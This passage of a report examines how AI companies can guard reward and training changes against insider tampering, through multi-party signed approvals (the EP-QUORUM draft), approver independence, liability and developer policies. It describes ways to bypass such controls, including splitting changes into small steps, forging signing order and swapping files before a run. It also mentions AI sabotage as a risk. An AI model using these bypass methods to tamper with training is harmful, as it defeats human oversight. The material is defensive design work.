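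Even an accurate card describes only one action at a time. Seven increases of 10% each look minor, but together they nearly double a weight. In the ASU tests, an attacker who split a large payment into small ones always succeeded when small payments needed no approval, and always failed once the gateway limited total payments over a period. The company should require approval for every change to a reward weight, however small, and the card should show the total change since the run began.

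### The checks in EP-QUORUM

A quorum is the set of approvals that together satisfy a multi-party rule. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) extends the draft on approval records to test a whole quorum. The company first writes a policy that lists the eligible approvers and their roles, the number of approvals required and the time allowed. A set of approvals passes only if it meets all these conditions.

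1. **Signatures.** Each signature is valid under the approver's enrolled key, and the device verified its user with a PIN or biometric. One bad signature fails the whole set.
2. **Action.** Every approval contains the hash of the action that is about to run.
3. **Role.** Each approver is on the policy's list in the role under which they signed. A genuine signature from an employee who isn't on the list fails.
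4. **People.** The approvers' identifiers differ from each other and from the initiator's.
5. **Keys.** The approvers' public keys also differ, which catches one key enrolled under two names.
6. **Threshold.** There are at least as many approvals as the policy requires.
7. **Order.** If the policy sets an order, the approvals follow it and their times increase.
8. **Time window.** Every approval falls within a set period of the first, 15 minutes unless the policy changes it.

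The action is also refused if the policy is malformed or a piece of evidence is missing. A policy can turn off the check on people but not the check on keys, so the AI company should make sure the check on people stays on.

Each approver also signs a hash of the policy. If an administrator lowers the threshold from two to one after Ben has signed, his approval does not count under the new version. The system that runs the action must get the policy from a source it trusts, because whoever submits the approvals could otherwise attach a weaker policy.

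### Four sets of approvals for one change

Suppose the policy for reward settings requires two approvals, in any order, within 15 minutes. It lists Ben as a training reviewer, and Carla and Dan as safety reviewers. Ana's agent proposes to raise the brevity weight in run 17 from 1 to 2. The times below come from the approvals.

| Approvals | Result |
|---|---|
| Ben at 14:00 and Carla at 14:06, both for a weight of 2 | Passes |
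| Ben at 14:00 for a weight of 2, Carla at 14:06 for a weight of 3 | Fails on action |
| Ben at 14:00 and Dan at 14:06, but the same key is enrolled for both | Fails on keys |
| Ben at 14:00 and Carla at 14:20, both for a weight of 2 | Fails on the time window |

Carla's approval in the second set would also fail if the weight were right but one file in the dataset had changed. In the last set, nobody has done anything wrong, but the two of them have to sign again. The time limit exists because once a quorum is half-finished, an attacker needs to deceive or compromise only the remaining approvers.

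Another set of approvals would pass when it shouldn't, because Schrock defines the initiator as whatever proposes the action, typically an AI agent. If the policy also listed Ana as an approver, her approval of her own agent's change would count. The company has to leave everyone behind the request off the list of approvers for that change.

### Links that did not prove order

The order of approvals doesn't affect whether two people agreed, but it matters if, say, the company wants Carla to sign only after Ben has finished testing the change. The recorded times are weak evidence that she waited, because whoever prepares the approvals can enter false times.

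Earlier versions of EP-QUORUM tried to prove the order of the approvals by linking them. Ben signed a record, C₁, containing the action hash, his identifier, the time and other fields. Carla signed her own record, C₂, which included a hash of C₁, so it seemed that she must have signed after Ben.

But C₁ exists before Ben signs it. The operator of the approval system could write C₁, hash it, put the hash in C₂ and have Carla sign C₂ in the morning. Ben could then sign C₁ that afternoon, and the finished records would look the same as if he had signed first.

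The September 2026 revision hashes Ben's completed approval instead. Let S₁ be C₁ together with his signature. Carla's record must now contain

link(S₁) = SHA-256(D ‖ S₁)

where D is a fixed label that marks the hash as belonging to this scheme, and S₁ is in the standard written form. Nobody can produce Ben's signature without his key, so nobody can calculate the link until he has signed. If Carla's signature covers the link, she signed after he did. Replacing Ben's signature with another valid one on the same record would change the link, and Carla would have to sign again.

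The link doesn't show what time either of them signed or whether Carla looked at Ben's decision. Companies can't repair old approvals by adding the new hashes, because the original signatures don't cover those hashes. Schrock requires new signatures if a policy calls for proof of the signing order.

### The limits of EP-QUORUM

The Bybit approvals would have met EP-QUORUM's main conditions, since different people validly signed the same transaction. Schrock's earlier draft requires signing software to generate the description it shows the approver from the exact action, but notes that a valid signature doesn't prove the software did so. The approver can optionally also sign a hash of the description, which lets someone check later that it matched the action but can't show that it reached the screen unaltered.

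Like the earlier draft, EP-QUORUM relies on enrolment to stop one person from holding several identities. Its checks also cannot detect that Ben and Carla have agreed to help Ana. However, Ben and Carla would leave signed evidence against themselves, which may deter them.

Approvers may also sign without understanding the change. Schrock suggests recording when each approver received, opened and approved a request, so that a company can question an approval given three seconds after opening. But the operator supplies those times, and an approver could leave the page open while doing something else.

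Schrock requires the system that executes the action to repeat all of the checks itself, without relying on the service that collected the approvals. For run 17, this means that the training software must hash the configuration, dataset and code it is about to load, compare the result with the hash that Ben and Carla signed, and record that it has used their approvals. It must also look up whether their keys are still valid, since Ben, for example, may have left after signing. Ana could still bypass the approvals if she can start a training job by some other route, or swap a file between the check and the start of the run. To prevent such a swap, the software should load the files from a locked copy that it has just hashed.

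EP-QUORUM is an Internet-Draft, a type of working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires on 10 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

The company has published checking programs in three languages and a shared set of test cases, which now includes approvals signed in reverse order. The programs come from one team and share one repository, and Schrock describes their agreement as a consistency check, not independent evidence. He doesn't claim to have formally proved the new links. These tests can show that a program follows the draft but not that the draft is right, since a program that followed the earlier version perfectly would have accepted Carla's morning signature as the second of the two.

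## Independence and accountability of the people who approve

Ben and Carla can each sign exactly the same change with their own keys and be unable to stop it. Suppose the run starts in 20 minutes, Ana's manager decides Ben's bonus, and Carla has never worked on reward settings. The request could still pass every check on identity, authorship and action binding.

An approver is independent if they can, in practice, judge a change and refuse it. They need knowledge, time and accurate information to judge it, and they must be able to refuse it without losing their job. Ben can be Ana's friend and still be independent, provided he would turn her down, while a stranger who needs her manager's goodwill may not be. The company can't directly observe whether an approver can judge or refuse a change, so it has to look at circumstances such as who sets their pay, how long they had to read the change,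 and what happened to the last person who refused one.

### Attribution, answerability and liability

Attribution means the company knows who approved. Answerability means the approver has to explain the decision to someone entitled to question it. Liability means the approver bears the consequences of a bad decision, such as dismissal, damages or prosecution.

A signature only shows who approved a change. The company may never ask the approver why they approved it, or it may ask, hear a poor answer and do nothing. It may also dismiss the approver without asking, which punishes them but teaches the other approvers nothing about how to review.

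The effect of answerability also depends on who the approver answers to. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the psychological research, found that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views towards it. If Ben has to explain his decisions to the manager who wants run 17 finished, answerability may make him more compliant. He should explain them to someone with no stake in the schedule.

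### Whether a named approval deters abuse

The usual argument for naming approvers is that people won't approve a bad change if they could lose their job over it. This assumes that the approver can understand the change, has time to do so, can refuse safely, and expects a bad approval to be found and punished.

Even a short change can be hard to understand. Ben can see that a weight goes from 1 to 2, but he and Ana may both be unable to predict how that will affect the finished model. Results from a small trial run would help if someone other than Ana's agents produced them.

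Time pressure is a smaller problem when approvers review only a few changes a month, unless the requester sets the deadline. The approvers should decide when they have read enough, and if the review is late, the run should wait.

Safe refusal and the fear of being caught matter together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one change in 200 is bad, Ben would notice half of the bad ones if he read carefully, and the company discovers and punishes one bad approval in five. If punishment costs him the equivalent of $500,000, careful reading saves him an average of

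1/200 × 1/2 × 1/5 × $500,000 = $250

per change. That is a weak incentive if a proper review takes a day and his own work piles up meanwhile.

Now suppose Ben has spotted a bad change. Approving it would cost him an expected $100,000, which is one-fifth of $500,000. If refusing would cost him a promotion worth $150,000, the threat of punishment isn't enough to make him refuse. Many people would refuse anyway because they are honest, but the company would then be relying on their honesty instead of the deterrent.

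For model training, the weakest assumption is that someone will discover a bad change. Signed approvals make it easy to find out who approved a change known to be bad, but Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that discovering it was bad can be hard.

Planting fake bad changes, suggested earlier as a way to measure attention, can make up for some of this because the company always knows when an approver misses one. If one request in ten is a plant, and the penalty for missing it is worth $5,000 to Ben, such as a temporary loss of approval rights, careful reading again saves him $250 per request (1/10 × 1/2 × $5,000). A frequent small penalty can therefore give him the same incentive as a rare ruinous one. But plants test only whether Ben notices a bad change, because he can refuse them without offending anyone powerful.

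### When each approver relies on the other

A second approver can make the first less careful. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording of what sounded like one of them having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

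*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment that resembles a scheduled review more closely than an emergency among strangers does. People monitored a simulated flight with a computer's help, either alone or in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the computer failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its advice when other information contradicted it.

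Suppose Ben would catch 80% of bad changes as the only approver. If he and Carla both kept up that standard and their misses were independent, they would catch 96% between them. If each relaxed to 50% because the other was there, they would catch 75%, less than Ben alone. Adding a second approver lowers the share caught whenever both fall below about 55%.

One remedy is to make each approver answer for a separate question. Ben might have to say in writing whether the trial run supports the stated purpose of the change, and Carla whether the change could favour any person or group. Neither can then assume that the other has covered their question. But only one person examines each question, so both should also record their own view of the whole change before seeing the other's.

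### Blame without control

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failures of an automated system over which they had limited control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

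Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters, and workers had been following orders to take shortcuts when testing valves. Another valve had been wrongly left closed two days earlier, and the control room had no indicator for it. Early newspaper reports still blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems, but it too stressed human failures over faulty equipment.

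An approver of AI-written changes could easily end up in the same position. If a model turns out to be harmful, the company can produce Ben's signature, even if he saw only a one-line description and had 15 minutes to decide. Naming an approver lets a company look careful with little effort. Liability should therefore depend on how much control each person had. The record of each approval should include what information Ben received, how long he had and who set the deadline, so that investigators can also question the people who arranged the review. Ana should answer for her request whether or not anyone approved it.

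This objection doesn't justify releasing approvers from all liability. If Ben signed without reading, even though he had the information, the time and the power to refuse, it is fair to blame him.

### Officer certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is a long-running example of named approval backed by serious penalties. It requires a company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify, for every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

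The Act avoids the worst of Elish's problem because it places the duty on the people with the most control over the accounts. It also makes them responsible for the controls that supply their information, so they can't easily plead ignorance.

Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has had mixed effects. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell. But after the Act, companies did more to manage profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives apparently switched to a method that was harder to detect. The fall also can't be attributed entirely to certification, because the Act changed many other rules at the same time and the accounting scandals had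 made people more cautious.

The evidence from investors' reactions is mixed. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant market response when the heads of large companies first certified their accounts in the summer of 2002, under an order that preceded the Act's requirement. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their CEOs certified the accounts.

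The criminal penalty is also hard to apply, because prosecutors have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who founded the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud, but Scrushy said he knew nothing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, later held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

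The Act's duty to evaluate controls is probably its most useful part for an AI company. A head of training who had to certify every quarter that no change had bypassed approval would have a personal reason to find any bypasses. But the switch to real business decisions suggests that a rule covering only reward settings would push a dishonest requester towards something the rule doesn't cover.

### Approvers with the same boss

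Sarbanes-Oxley requires both the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a company's financial reports, but the finance chief normally works for the chief executive. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (2011), Feng, Ge and colleagues compared companies that had manipulated their accounts with similar companies that had not. Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies had no more to gain from a higher share price than those at the other companies, and they faced heavy legal risks. Chief executives at the manipulating companies had more to gain and more power than those at the other companies. Feng and colleagues concluded that the finance chiefs had probably given in to pressure from their chief executives.

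Suppose Ana and Ben work for the head of post-training, Carla works for the head of security, and both heads report to the chief executive. If the head of post-training wants the change, Carla can refuse without defying her own boss. If the chief executive wants it, Ben and Carla would both have to refuse someone they depend on. Separate teams therefore protect only against people below the lowest boss both approvers share, and in most companies everyone ultimately reports to the chief executive.

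Two subordinates are still better than none, because the executive has to persuade both and each becomes a possible witness. But he can hide his purpose by calling the change routine and the deadline urgent, so the approvers may not realise that there is anything to resist.

The independence and accountability of approvers matter most for secret loyalties because, according to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, leaders within AI projects are the people most likely to plant one. The report recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders, strong independent boards, and whistleblower protection. It also notes that many security measures could slow work down and create legal risk.

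| Arrangement | Whom it can restrain | Weak point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers from separate teams | The requester and the requester's manager | Both teams answer to the chief executive | A second team has to learn the work |
| Protected refusal | Superiors who would punish a refusal | Retaliation can be subtle | Mistaken refusals cause delay |
| Board involvement | The chief executive | Directors rely on managers for information | Directors' time, and long waits |
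| Outside approvers | The chief executive and the board | They may depend on the company for work | Exposure of secrets, delay and fees |

Protected refusal means that an approver's "no" takes effect at once, without the approver having to persuade anyone, and that the approver's manager can't overturn it. The company could require an independent review before anyone dismisses, demotes or transfers an approver within a year of a refusal. If the system chose approvers at random from several eligible people, it could tell Ana that somebody refused without telling her who. Auditors would still need the name, and an executive who could demand the log from them would learn it too.

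A board can decide who may remove an approver, hear appeals from approvers who feel pressured, and approve or reject the chief executive's requests for exceptions to the rule. It can't review every reward weight, and most directors couldn't judge one, but these decisions should be rare enough for a board to handle. The board's oversight adds little if the chief executive dominates it.

Outside approvers don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, though he may decide whether to renew their contracts. They would have to understand the company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. It seems sensible to reserve them for a few decisions, such as whether to waive the approval rule or approve a change the chief executive personally asked for.

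### What AI developers say about senior insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes the chief executive among the people to restrict. Once AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to allow for unauthorised modification of models, and Anthropic expects it to need compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO".

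This recommendation is for the whole industry and doesn't require two people to approve changes to training. Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, so the matching recommendations didn't yet apply. By August it was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its published roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate such research as soon as early 2027. Waiting for the threshold is risky because controls on a chief executive take time to build, and he will have to approve most of them.

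The policy's changelog also explains why Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of its 2025 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main dangers at the time were large numbers of users getting around safeguards and AI systems committing sabotage. That reasoning doesn't cover an employee who stays at the company and alters what the next model learns.

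Anthropic's decisions still rest largely with its executives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors and has no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

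Changes to the policy need the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company has always been able to revise the policy. A chief executive with a compliant board could therefore remove these protections by revising it, though Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

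Employees who object have some protection. They can report breaches of the scaling policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy doesn't require this for reports about the chief executive. According to Anthropic (2026)'s log of policy updates, the company expanded its reporting channels in early 2026 and let staff make informal inquiries about possible breaches. Because these protections apply to breaches of the scaling policy, they might not cover an approver who refused a reward change for some other reason.

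#### Records of development work

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. AI would search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated a model's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after-the-fact monitoring now covers most internal use of its frontier agents.

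Such records would make attribution much stronger and could expose changes that bypassed approval. But someone has to act on an alert, and the public roadmap doesn't say who would receive one about the chief executive. If the recipient works for him, the problem of a common superior recurs. Sending a copy of the alert to the board or an outside body would help.

The roadmap also describes an oversight process that Anthropic ran on a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, looking for conflicts with its published constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. The process caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but they provide little assurance against a deliberate change by someone who knows how the check works,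 and a sample can easily miss a single altered line.

#### Other developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient. Leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. As at Anthropic, these experts work for the people they advise.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level that would stop anyone outside the core research team from accessing raw model weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. Such a rule limits how many people could tamper with a model alone, but it doesn't cover the core team, whose members would find tampering easiest. Later versions refer to security levels developed by RAND instead.

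These frameworks deal mostly with dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights. Anthropic's is the most explicit of the three that a chief executive could be a threat, but only in its recommendations for the industry.

### Outside evaluators without a vote

Anthropic's policy sets independence tests for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and the people above them also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, and the Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Ben and Carla would fail the financial test because employees usually own shares, but a company could easily apply the tests on relationships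 and reporting chains to its internal approvers.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a company in public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Criticism like this can lead a company to revise a document, but Anthropic didn't need METR's agreement to carry on.

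Outside evaluators' access has widened quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot assessed the danger from misaligned agents, not whether an executive could push a harmful change past staff. Evaluators' right to publish has varied. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

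In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

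Evaluators inside a company may notice that approvers are signing under pressure, and the prospect of a public report may deter an executive. But the announced powers are to investigate and report, not to withhold one of the approvals a change needs. By the time a report appears, the training run may have finished and its model may be helping to train the next one. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators. According to the roadmap, it will cover the evaluators' funding, access and protection of their independence, but the roadmap doesn't mention giving them a veto.
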